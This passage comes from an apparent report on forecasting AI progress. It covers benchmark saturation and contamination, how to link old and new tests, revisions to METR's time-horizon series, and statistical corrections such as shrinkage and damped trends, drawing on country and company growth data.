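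To avoid this, a forecaster can measure gains against the method behind today's leading models and use that baseline throughout. The drawback is a shorter record, which is more likely to miss the occasional large jump.

Both of Gundlach and colleagues' rates are inexact. If the gap between the LSTM and Transformer slopes were 25% larger or smaller, the 63% rate would become roughly 40% to 80%. The 0% rate depends on the mixture-of-experts gain staying at 2×, but Forethought cites two studies in which that gain grew with compute.

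The gain from better algorithms also depends on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20× gain, compared with 32× from ten years of Moore's law.

### Why benchmarks need replacing

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer distinguish them. Scores on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert-level reasoning across many disciplines, have risen quickly. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% when they introduced it in January 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

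Measurements become less precise well before models score 100%. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite had few tasks that long, and the human completion times for many of the long tasks were guessed rather than measured. In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

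Near saturation, small choices in the analysis also matter more. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. According to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curves would lower recent horizons by up to 35%. Errors like these change the slope because they affect recent models more than earlier ones.

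Contamination is another reason to replace a benchmark. If test questions and answers get into the training data, a model can score well by reproducing the answers. METR limits the risk by keeping about 85% of its tasks private.

Developers can also train toward a test without seeing its questions, by choosing practice problems that resemble them. A critic writing at Transformer, an AI news site, argues that leading companies tune their models aggressively for all the benchmarks METR has used to check whether its trend holds in other fields. If so, the agreement between those benchmarks is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, whose setup has not been a focus of recent training. However, WeirdML V2 had only about a year of earlier data,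 so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

Contamination and training toward the test both let a model reach the chosen score with less compute, so they look like efficiency gains. A new test removes some of this false gain, but new tests are becoming expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

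### Linking an old test to a new one

A forecaster who switches tests needs to keep the series comparable:

1. Introduce the new test before the old one saturates, so that some models score in the middle range on both.
2. Run both tests on the same models, including the oldest ones still available, with the same tools and settings.
3. Use the shared models to work out how scores on one test correspond to scores on the other.
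4. Refit the whole history on the linked scale, rather than adding new points to the end of the old line.
5. Report the slope before and after the switch, for the same models and dates.

The third step often leaves room for judgement. Here is an invented example with four models released a year apart. The scores are time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Not run |
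| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 16 | 16 |
| D | Too good to measure | 128 |

One forecaster notices that both tests give the same score for model C, the most recent model measured on both, so they attribute the difference in B's scores to noise and treat a minute on one test as equal to a minute on the other. The history becomes 1, 4, 16, 128. Growth averages 5× a year and seems to have sped up, from 4× to 8×.

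Another forecaster accepts B's scores as measured. Between B and C, the horizon grew 4× on the old test and 8× on the new one, so this forecaster counts every 8× on the new test as 4× on the old. That puts D at 64 minutes on the old scale, and the history of 1, 4, 16 and 64 minutes shows steady growth of 4× a year. Converted to the new test's scale, the same history shows steady growth of 8× a year.

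Both links are defensible, but projecting the latest year's growth another three years gives 512× if minutes are equal on the two tests and 64× in old-test units if the new test stretches the scale. Running model A on the new test would help decide between the two links. It should score about 1 minute if minutes are equal and about 15 seconds if the scale is stretched.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that more data would not solve the problem. Benchmark scores can rank models, but they don't show how much better one is than another, because a one-point gain may reflect a small improvement on one part of the scale and a large one on another. Showing that AI progress is speeding up would require a scale on which every point represents the same amount of ability, and Lewis thinks no such scale exists. On this view, rerunning model A would show how the two tests relate, but not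 which of them measures ability in equal steps.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links many benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. It is based on item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates people's ability and questions' difficulty together. For ECI, the test-takers are models and each benchmark plays the part of a question. In the form that Ho, Denain and colleagues used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

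score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer searches for the values that best match all the recorded scores.

This lets the index compare models that never took the same test. Suppose α is 1 for both an easy and a hard benchmark. If an old model has an ability of 0 and scores 50% on the easy benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty is also 0. A middle model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its ability is 2. It scores 27% on the hard one, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is 3. A new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is 4.

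The comparison between old and new depends entirely on the middle model and on the assumed α. If α were 2 for the hard benchmark, the same scores would put the new model at 3 instead of 4. We can't tell which value is right from the middle and new models' scores on that one benchmark. Overlap matters because more models with useful scores on both benchmarks would narrow the range of plausible values for α.

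ECI's units are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so it makes no sense to say that one model has twice the ECI of another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that ECI can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie ability to an outside quantity such as human working time, but that this makes the result harder to interpret.

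Some forecasters translate ECI scores into time horizons to get units people understand. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such translations with figures that OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work. At 80% success, the translated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The translation may be wrong, but the companies' figures also describe messier work than the benchmark tasks, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the translation.

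### HLE-Diamond and the Artificial Analysis index

Replacement tests often have no published link between their scores and those on the old tests. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which created *Humanity's Last Exam*, have issued a refined version of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. That score can't be compared with Fable 5.2's 74.2% on the original, because the model, the questions and the tester all differ. Linking the two scales would require several models to take both versions under the same conditions.

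The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has a similar problem, because replacing some of its component benchmarks can change every model's score. When Aaron Scher used the index to estimate catch-up progress, models from 2025 or earlier had already reached 45. Artificial Analysis announced version 5 of the index in October 2026, and in November it scored Meta's new Muse Wonder at 44 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65.

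Anyone who combined scores from both versions would conclude that Muse Wonder hadn't caught up with models from 2025. To extend Scher's analysis, a forecaster would need version 5 scores for the older models or old-version scores for the new ones.

### METR's time-horizon series

METR has published enough detail about its revisions to show how much of a change in trend came from new models and how much from new tasks. For most tasks, METR times skilled people and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts. In the original method, it then fits this curve for each model:

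ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes people time t, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the t at which the right-hand side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates gives the doubling time.

Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR published the trend on both suites:

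| Tasks | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3× |
| Original suite, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Original suite, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6× |
| Original suite, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10× |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2019 (early models on old tasks) | 196 days | 3.6× |
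| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |
| New, longer tasks, November 2026 | Public models up to November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10× |

The trend was getting steeper before METR changed any tasks. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time on METR's suite at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By January 2026, the doubling time on the original suite was already 109 days for models released since 2024, or about 10× growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* presents the same rate, up from 3× before 2024, as the main news from the revised suite.

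The new tasks then made the recent trend even steeper, shortening the doubling time by 21% for the trend since 2023 and by 19% for the trend since 2024. This was partly because they lowered the estimates for older models. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. The stretched scale in the invented example produced the same pattern. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

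METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but this had little effect. It ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software, and their horizons were almost the same. The horizon of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. The remaining difference is that METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so the fits for the two suites use different sets of models.

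The original long-run trend was 1.7 doublings per year. For models since 2024, the rate was 3.4 on the original tasks and 4.1 on the new ones. Roughly two thirds of the increase therefore comes from looking at newer models over a more recent period, and roughly a third from the revised suite.

The trend fitted to the full history didn't change, but that is weak evidence that the two suites agree, because METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old estimates in both fits. If the new tasks would have lowered those models' horizons too, the refitted long-run doubling time would be shorter than 196 days.

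*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. In January, the revised suite had given 4.3 months for the trend since 2023 and 2.9 months for the trend since 2024, so whether the November figure represents a speed-up depends on which of these a forecaster compares it with. The original suite had also given 109 days, or about 3.6 months, in January, so the fall from 7 months to 3.6 does not depend on the longer tasks.

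New tasks also make old forecasts harder to judge. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. Public models have since reached up to 27 hours, but on harder tasks than METR was using when she made the forecast. Scoring her prediction fairly would require the same models' results on the earlier suite, which can't reliably measure horizons that long.

The November update also covers more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 3.6-month figure comes largely from software tasks, so it may not describe progress on work that depends more on judgement.

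### How robust the doubling time is

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of the revised suite. METR had assumed that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR had assumed.

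Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that improves steadily would seem to improve suddenly as it crossed the flat region. The new method changed horizons between 2 and 15 minutes the most, moving some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. It also predicted results on held-out tasks better on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures, although some differences were small compared with their error bars.

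They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each system's estimated ability instead of its horizon and rescaled the estimates, the result was almost identical to METR's original series. METR's line may therefore track ability better than it tracks human time. But they see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same pattern, since the rise in difficulty with task length could flatten or steepen again. A suite with longer tasks could then show a change in growth caused by the tasks themselves.

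A check of the human times gave more reassuring results. METR treats the average time for each task as exact, even if only a few people succeeded or an expert had to guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable:

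- Including uncertainty about human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking people's failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The slope is steadier because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the line up or down without tilting it. If all the true horizons were 2.3 times longer, the doubling time would be the same.

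An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler suggests one possible cause that the available data couldn't test. METR may have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks. The measured times for those tasks would then be too short relative to the easier ones, so METR would understate both the horizons of the best models and the growth rate. For instance, if a true tenfold increase in human time were measured as eightfold, growth in the logarithm of the horizon would be about 10% too low.

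The 10% limit applies to the treatment of human times, not to the choice of tasks. METR's revision of the suite changed the doubling time since 2023 by 21%. Even an accurately measured slope doesn't determine the future trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four trend models fit the revised data equally well but make very different forecasts.

### Carrying a new scale into an efficiency estimate

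Changing the tasks can distort an efficiency estimate if the forecaster updates only part of the calculation. Whitfill and colleagues' formula, for example, divides growth in time horizons by an elasticity of about 0.45, then subtracts growth in compute.

With compute growing 4.5× a year and an elasticity of horizons to compute of 0.45, the original tasks' 165-day doubling time implies an efficiency gain of about 6.7× a year. At the same elasticity, the revised tasks' 131-day doubling time implies about 16×. But if the new tasks only stretch the scale, extra compute will also raise the new horizons by more. The elasticity would then rise to about 0.57, and the efficiency gain would still be 6.7×.

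To find out, someone would need to run the same model families on both suites and estimate the elasticity again. This gets harder as the tasks get longer, because the smaller models in each family may fail almost every long task, and it is hard to estimate the benefit of extra compute from scores near zero.

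## Correcting a high growth rate toward the average

A measured rate of progress can be too high even if the forecaster has used the same scale throughout. People often notice a rate because it is high, and a high measurement is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate. Forecasters can correct for this by moving the rate part of the way toward the average of comparable cases. If they expect progress to slow, they can use a damped trend, in which the growth rate shrinks every year. For a measured gain of 10× a year, either correction can cut a three-year projection from 1,000× to less than 100×.

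### Why a striking rate is probably an overestimate

Suppose ten teams measure an efficiency gain that is really 3× a year, and each estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of two. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 8.7× a year on average. Anyone who relies on that estimate will overstate the yearly gain almost threefold, even if the team that produced it made no mistakes. The same thing happens when one team tries ten benchmarks or ten starting dates and reports only the steepest trend.

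Chance affects both progress and its measurement. If a three-year window happens to contain more big discoveries than usual, the gain is real but unlikely to recur at the same pace. Either way, the next measurement will probably be closer to average, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

In a real deceleration, the underlying rate falls. Suppose one study finds gains of 10× a year for one three-year period and 4× for the next. The underlying rate may have been 4× all along, or it may have dropped. There are two ways to investigate:

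- **Measure the earlier period again with independent data.** If the 10× came from measurement error, the new estimate should be well below it. If the new estimate is also 10×, the gain was real, though luck may still have contributed.
- **Compare many series.** Regression to the mean pulls high rates down and low rates up. It also works backward in time, so the fastest series in the later period tend to have been closer to average in the earlier one. If the whole field has decelerated, most series should be slower in the later period, including many that were slow to begin with.

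If the rate was 4× all along, a forecaster has no reason to expect it to keep falling. But if researchers are running out of ideas, the rate may soon fall to 2×.

### Shrinking the rate toward an average

The correction for regression to the mean is known as shrinkage:

forecast = μ + ρ(x − μ)

Here x is the observed rate, μ is the average rate in comparable cases, and ρ is the share of the variance in observed rates that persists. The forecast rate, x and μ are all logarithms of yearly growth factors. The forecast is the same as a straight-line extrapolation when ρ is 1, and is based only on the average rate when ρ is 0.

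Suppose the observed gain is 10× a year, comparable cases average 3×, and ρ is 0.3. The natural logarithms of 10 and 3 are 2.30 and 1.10, so the logarithm of the forecast is 1.10 + 0.3 × 1.20 = 1.46, which is 4.3× a year. At that rate, the total gain is about 80× after three years and about 1,500× after five, compared with 1,000× and 100,000× at the observed rate.

These values only illustrate the method, because nobody has measured ρ for AI efficiency. If the underlying rates are stable and the rest of the variation is error, then

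ρ = variance of true rates ÷ (variance of true rates + variance of errors)

For example, if true rates in comparable cases typically differ from their average by a factor of 2, and measurements are typically off by a factor of 3, the log variances are (ln 2)² = 0.48 and (ln 3)² = 1.21. That makes ρ equal to 0.48/(0.48 + 1.21), or about 0.28.

Published error bars give very different values of ρ. Anson Ho's 80% interval for the current rate, 2× to 50× a year, corresponds to a typical error of a factor of 3.5. With the same spread of true rates, that makes ρ about 0.23. The regression on compute and date in Ho and colleagues' 2025 study had a 95% interval of 7× to 40×, which corresponds to an error of a factor of 1.6 and a ρ of 0.71. But that interval doesn't include uncertainty about the method itself, so 0.71 is probably too high.

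A forecaster should also check whether an estimate has already been corrected. Ho's best guess of 10× a year is a judgement based on both high and low estimates, so shrinking it again could count the low estimates twice. Similarly, Aaron Scher measured a weighted average of 60× a year but expected 20× for the following year. The formula also gives 20× if the average is 3× and ρ is 0.63.

Shrinkage limits the largest errors, but it makes the projection too low when the high growth rate is real. If the true rate is 3× a year, the straight-line projection of 100,000× after five years is about 410 times too high, and the shrunk projection is 6 times too high. If the true rate is 10× a year, the straight-line projection is correct and the shrunk projection is 68 times too low.

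### Damping the trend

Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, developed a method that lets a trend fade as the forecast reaches further ahead. Applied to the logarithm of efficiency, y, with a latest yearly growth of b, the forecast for h years ahead is

y + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × b

The damping parameter φ is the fraction of the growth rate that carries over from one year to the next. At φ = 1 the forecast continues the trend in a straight line, and at φ = 0 it is flat.

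With φ = 0.8 and a starting rate of 10× a year, the gains in the next five years are 6.3×, 4.4×, 3.3×, 2.6× and 2.1×. They multiply to about 490×, compared with 100,000× for a straight-line extrapolation. The sum of the powers of φ stays below φ/(1 − φ), which is 4 here, so the total gain stays below 10⁴, or 10,000×.

φ can also stand for the chance that a trend survives another year. Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, describe a model in which the current trend continues with probability φ at each step and otherwise breaks off. At 3× a year with φ = 0.9, for instance, the damped five-year gain is 57×, the same as the logarithmic average for growth that has a 10% chance each year of stopping for good. A damped forecast can therefore be a reasonable average even if progress never slows gradually, because some trends continue at full speed while others stop.

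Shrinkage and damping differ most over long periods, because shrinkage lowers the growth rate once and then holds it constant, while damping keeps lowering it until growth stops. A forecaster can combine them by letting the rate decay toward the average of comparable cases instead of zero.

| Rule, starting from a measured 10× a year | Gain after three years | Gain after five years | Gain after ten years |
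|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1,000× | 100,000× | 10 billion× |
| Decay toward 3× a year, φ = 0.8 | 280× | 6,200× | 4.3 million× |
| Shrink once toward 3× a year, ρ = 0.3 | 80× | 1,500× | 2.2 million× |
| Damp toward no growth, φ = 0.8 | 90× | 490× | 3,700× |

Forecasters usually estimate φ by choosing the value that minimizes past one-step forecast errors, then testing it on later data left out of the fit. AI efficiency has too few reliable yearly measurements for this. Another approach is to start from a ceiling, such as the median of about 160,000× in Epoch AI's interactive model. A trend that starts at 10× a year levels off at that ceiling if φ is about 0.84, which gives a five-year gain of about 1,100×. This estimate depends on the ceiling, which comes from a poll of colleagues.

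### Growth rates of countries

National economies provide a large test of whether high growth lasts. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, calculated growth in income per person for up to 142 countries in each decade from 1950 to 2010. They checked how well a country's growth in one decade predicted its growth in the next, using a simple regression whose slope corresponds to ρ.

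| Decade used to predict | Decade predicted | Slope | Share of variation explained | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 1960s | 0.38 | 13% | 66 |
| 1960s | 1970s | 0.38 | 12% | 108 |
| 1970s | 1980s | 0.32 | 11% | 142 |
| 1980s | 1990s | 0.29 | 13% | 142 |
| 1990s | 2000s | 0.21 | 6% | 142 |

A country that grew 5 percentage points faster than average in one decade tended to grow only 1 to 2 points faster in the next. Even less of the difference remained over longer gaps, and growth in the 1970s had essentially no correlation with growth in the 2000s.

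Pritchett and Summers applied this to China, whose income per person grew 9.7% a year from 2000 to 2010. At that rate, its total output would rise from $8.9 trillion in 2013 to $60 trillion in 2033. With ordinary regression to the mean, it would reach about $20 trillion. They could not say when or why growth would slow, and compared the forecast to predicting that a baseball player on a hot streak will return to near his usual average.

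They also looked at every episode in which a country grew more than 6% a year. There were 28, and 7 were still under way when the data ended. Of the 21 that had finished, 19 ended in slower growth, and the median rate afterwards was 2.1%, close to the world average. The typical episode lasted nine years, although the method could not detect episodes shorter than eight years. Some ended abruptly. Brazil grew 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly at all for 22 years. That fall is much larger than shrinkage predicts, so a forecaster who shrinks the central estimate should still keep a wide range around it.

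Professional forecasters seem to adjust high or low growth rates too little toward the average. In its 2013 forecasts, the International Monetary Fund expected countries to keep 48% of their past difference from average growth. Over comparable earlier periods, they had kept about 26%.

The case for shrinking a high growth rate toward the average is weaker because fast growth lasted longer than slow growth. The average slope was 0.44 for countries above the mean and 0.07 for those below it. In the AI example, a ρ of 0.44 would give 5.1× a year instead of 4.3×. In the most recent data, however, fast growth did not last longer than slow growth.

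These slopes also describe decades, while AI forecasters often measure a rate over two or three years. Suppose a country's distance from average growth shrinks by 20% a year, as with φ = 0.8. The correlation between one decade's average and the next is then 0.29, close to the measured slopes, but between adjacent three-year periods it is 0.64. If AI progress behaved in the same way, a forecaster with accurate three-year data should use a ρ of 0.64 for the next three years, which gives a gain of 270× instead of 80×. Measurement error in the three-year data would lower ρ.

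The slopes also combine regression to the mean with real deceleration, since a country may have grown quickly by luck or because of conditions that later changed. This doesn't matter for predicting the next decade, but a forecaster who takes ρ from this study and also damps the trend may correct twice for the same slowdown.

### Growth rates of companies

Persistence also depends on what one measures. *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) studied US companies from 1951 to 1998, an average of about 2,900 a year. It counted how many grew faster than each year's median for several years in a row. If growth were independent from year to year, half would beat the median for one year, a quarter for two years in a row, and 3.1% for five.

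| Measure | Above the median five years running | Above the median ten years running |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| Sales | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| Operating income | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Earnings | 3.0% | 0.2% |

Sales growth persisted but earnings growth did not, and this pattern was much the same among companies that had already done well. Of the companies whose sales had beaten the median three years running, 22.8% beat it in each of the next three years, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance. For earnings, the figure was exactly 12.5%. Even technology companies, which many investors expect to keep growing, had five-year runs of earnings growth in only 4.1% of cases.

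The counts leave out companies that disappeared during the period. To check the effect, Chan and colleagues compared companies that lasted ten years with those that lasted at least five but fewer than ten. Five-year runs of earnings growth occurred in 3.4% of the first group and 2.3% of the second. Among technology companies, the figures were 5.2% and 3.2%. Records of AI progress have a similar problem if researchers stop tracking unproductive benchmarks and methods.

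Chan and colleagues attribute the contrast to competition. A company can keep increasing its sales by cutting prices or entering new markets, but high profits attract rivals. The same explanation applies to an AI developer's lead over its rivals. When a rival copies a better training method, the leader loses its advantage, but the field keeps the efficiency gain. The lack of persistence in earnings is therefore weak evidence that progress across the field will slow.

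### Damped trends in forecasting competitions

The evidence for damping comes mainly from business and economic data. In 1985, Gardner and McKenzie tested their method on 1,001 series, including company and industry sales, national economic statistics and population figures. They hid the last 6 to 18 observations of each series and compared the damped forecasts with those from Holt's method, which extends the latest trend in a straight line.

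| Steps ahead | Mean error, damped trend | Mean error, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% |
| All horizons | 16.2% | 18.1% |

Most of the advantage came from avoiding very large errors. The median errors were much closer, at 8.4% and 8.8%.

The yearly data, which most resemble AI efficiency records, showed no clear gain from damping the trend. In a subset of 111 series that Gardner and McKenzie examined by type, most of the yearly ones had a strong trend. The fitting procedure damped only about 20% of the yearly series, and its average accuracy on them was about the same as the straight line's. It damped more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series, whose trends were more erratic. Gardner and McKenzie also reported on a commercial system that damped every series, whether or not the trend was strong. It made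 some extremely large errors, forecasting well below the data when a strong trend continued.

Later tests used data from the M-competitions, in which forecasters predict the hidden final part of many series. In 2009, Gardner and McKenzie found that the best fit to the 3,003 series from the third competition included damping in 70% or 84% of cases, depending on how they set the starting values. For the yearly series alone, the figures were 57% and 71%, so an undamped line still described many yearly trends best.

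The fourth competition (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018, *The M4 Competition*) had 100,000 series, 23,000 of them yearly. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) put damping first among their recommendations in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*. After the competition, they tried a very crude version of damping that projects only half of the average past growth. Its average percentage error on the yearly series was 13.55%, slightly below the 13.91% of the more elaborate method they had entered. Halving a gain of 10× a year on a logarithmic scale gives 3.2× a year, or about 320× over five years.

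The yearly M4 series grew much more slowly than AI efficiency. To imitate them, Castle and colleagues simulated series with average growth of about 3% a year and typical yearly shocks more than twice that size. Judging by Farmer and Lafond's data, a technology improving 3× a year would have shocks somewhat smaller than its trend. Damping helps most when a trend is hard to distinguish from noise, so the M4 result probably overstates how much forecasters should damp AI trends.

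A forecaster also has to decide whether to damp yearly amounts or yearly growth factors. Efficiency projections need damped growth factors. *Exponential smoothing with a damped multiplicative trend* tested this approach on the monthly series from the third competition and reported encouraging results. A later review by Gardner, *Exponential smoothing*, concluded that a damped trend applied to every series was still difficult to beat.

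### Which cases are comparable with AI

Shrinkage needs an average to shrink toward, and forecasters can make a case for several. With an observed rate of 10× a year and ρ = 0.3, the choice changes the result enormously:

| Comparable cases | Average gain per year | Corrected forecast per year | Five-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for very large textbook problems (Sherry and Thompson) | 1.28× | 2.4× | 75× |
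| Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 (Hernandez and Brown) | 1.7× | 2.9× | 200× |
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 3× | 4.3× | 1,500× |
| Language models on a combined benchmark scale (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 6× | 7.0× | 17,000× |

Textbook algorithms are the largest group, but most of them solve mature problems, and far fewer people work on them than on language models. Earlier AI systems are more similar to language models, but there are very few of them. The two language-model averages share some of their data with the estimate of the current rate, so treating either as independent partly shrinks the trend toward itself.

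A rate of 3× a year is a reasonable choice for comparing AI with AI. It lies between the 1.7× for image classifiers and the 3.9× that Hernandez and Brown's machine translation result implies. But three fields are too few to estimate how much true rates vary, which a forecaster needs to know to choose ρ.

Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies seem an imperfect alternative, because even the fastest improved only 2.3× a year. Their test also doesn't show directly whether fast technologies slow down. Forecasts up to about 11 years ahead had little overall bias, but that could also happen if fast technologies slowed while slow ones sped up. Splitting the forecasts by initial speed would show whether this happened.

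Treating AI as one country among many has another problem. Pritchett and Summers found that countries' growth rates regress toward the world average, but this has no bearing on whether the world average itself will fall. The rate of progress at one company or on one benchmark has an obvious group average to regress toward. The pace of the whole field may be more like the world average, or like growth in the richest countries, which has been very stable.

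Denmark is an extreme example of extrapolation working. Its income per person grew 1.9% a year around the turn of the twentieth century. Extending that rate from 1916 to 2010 gives $23,212 in constant prices, close to the actual $23,513. Pritchett and Summers don't accept this as a general defence of extrapolation. Denmark had been growing at close to the average rate, so correcting its rate toward the average would have made almost no difference to the forecast. They add that the argument is partly circular, since a country becomes rich by keeping up its growth. Argentina was about as rich as France or Germany in 1890 but didn't keep up its growth.

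Supporters of straight-line extrapolation can make a similar argument with Moore's Law, though one famous success shows only that a fast trend can last for decades, not how often that happens. When Moore's Law was new, a cautious forecaster might have shrunk its growth rate, a doubling every two years, toward an ordinary industrial improvement of, say, 5% a year. With ρ = 0.3, the forecast would have been about a 250-fold increase over 40 years, while twenty doublings make about a million-fold. People cite Moore's Law because it lasted, and they seldom cite trends from the same period that failed.

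These comparisons lead to opposite rules about who has to justify a forecast. Pritchett and Summers want anyone who predicts continued fast growth to explain why it should last. Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, wants anyone who predicts that AI progress will suddenly stop to explain why. Pritchett and Summers' rule is more convincing for a rate that someone picked out because it was high, or that comes from a short window on one benchmark, while Aschenbrenner's is more convincing for a rate that several methods have found over many years.

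### When shrinking makes a forecast worse

Shrinkage assumes that the average is stable. If growth is accelerating, the average of past cases is out of date, and shrinking toward it moves the forecast in the wrong direction. World economic output grew by a small fraction of 1% a year for most of history and by several per cent a year in the late twentieth century. A forecaster who kept shrinking the current rate toward the average of all earlier centuries would have repeatedly underestimated growth as industrialisation spread.

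China shows the same problem in the country data. Its income per person grew 7.6% a year from 1977 to 1991. Shrinking that rate toward a world average of 2%, with ρ = 0.3, gives 3.7% a year, which would have doubled incomes by 2010. Growth instead rose to 8.6% a year, and incomes grew about fivefold. Extrapolating the 7.6% rate would have predicted about a fourfold increase. Korea's growth also sped up, from 6.3% a year over 20 years to 8.4% a year over the next nine. But these were the only two accelerations among the 21 completed episodes of very fast growth, so shrinking would still have been the better rule for most countries.

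Greenblatt's doubling times for METR's time horizons imply growth of 3.3× a year historically, 3.9× in 2024 and 6.5× in 2025. Shrinking the 2024 rate toward the historical one, with ρ = 0.3, gives a forecast of 3.5× for 2025. Assuming the 2024 rate continues gives 3.9×. Both forecasts were too low, but the second was closer.

Cotra's 2020 report shows the risk of discounting a high rate of efficiency growth. Her discount to about 30% a year was a judgement about relevance, not a statistical correction, but it had the same effect, and later estimates were much higher. But a forecaster who never adjusts high estimates toward the average will accept every one that was high by luck. Forecasters face this choice again with the faster loss reductions of 2026, because a few months of data could reflect either luck or a new trend.

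A forecaster can allow for both possibilities by giving each a probability. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the five-year gain will be the shrunk 1,500× and a 30% chance that the measured rate of 10× a year is real and will continue, giving 100,000×. The average on a logarithmic scale is about 5,200×. Neither case would produce that gain, so the forecaster should report both outcomes and their probabilities along with the average.

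### What could cause a real slowdown

A forecast that growth will slow is easier to check when the forecaster gives a cause. Growth may slow because researchers have already found the easiest improvements. Erdil and Sevilla found that record improvements on machine learning benchmarks shrank over time, which fits this explanation. But a new approach can make more easy gains available, as training models to reason at length did. Efficiency gains could also slow if the number of researchers or the compute for experiments grew more slowly.

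Some sources of efficiency have a fixed limit. In the AlexNet series, cutting the number of passes through the training images from 90 to 4 accounted for about 22× of the 44× gain. A network that trains on every image needs at least one pass, so this source can provide at most another 4×. If further progress had come only from cutting passes, at the series' average rate of 1.7× a year, that 4× would have run out in less than three years.

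Other gains come from correcting a mistake, and their size depends on how large the mistake was. Once developers split compute between parameters and text in the best proportion, as the Chinchilla study recommended, they can't save any more by rebalancing. Switching from raw to filtered web text is also largely a one-time gain, although developers can keep improving the filtering.

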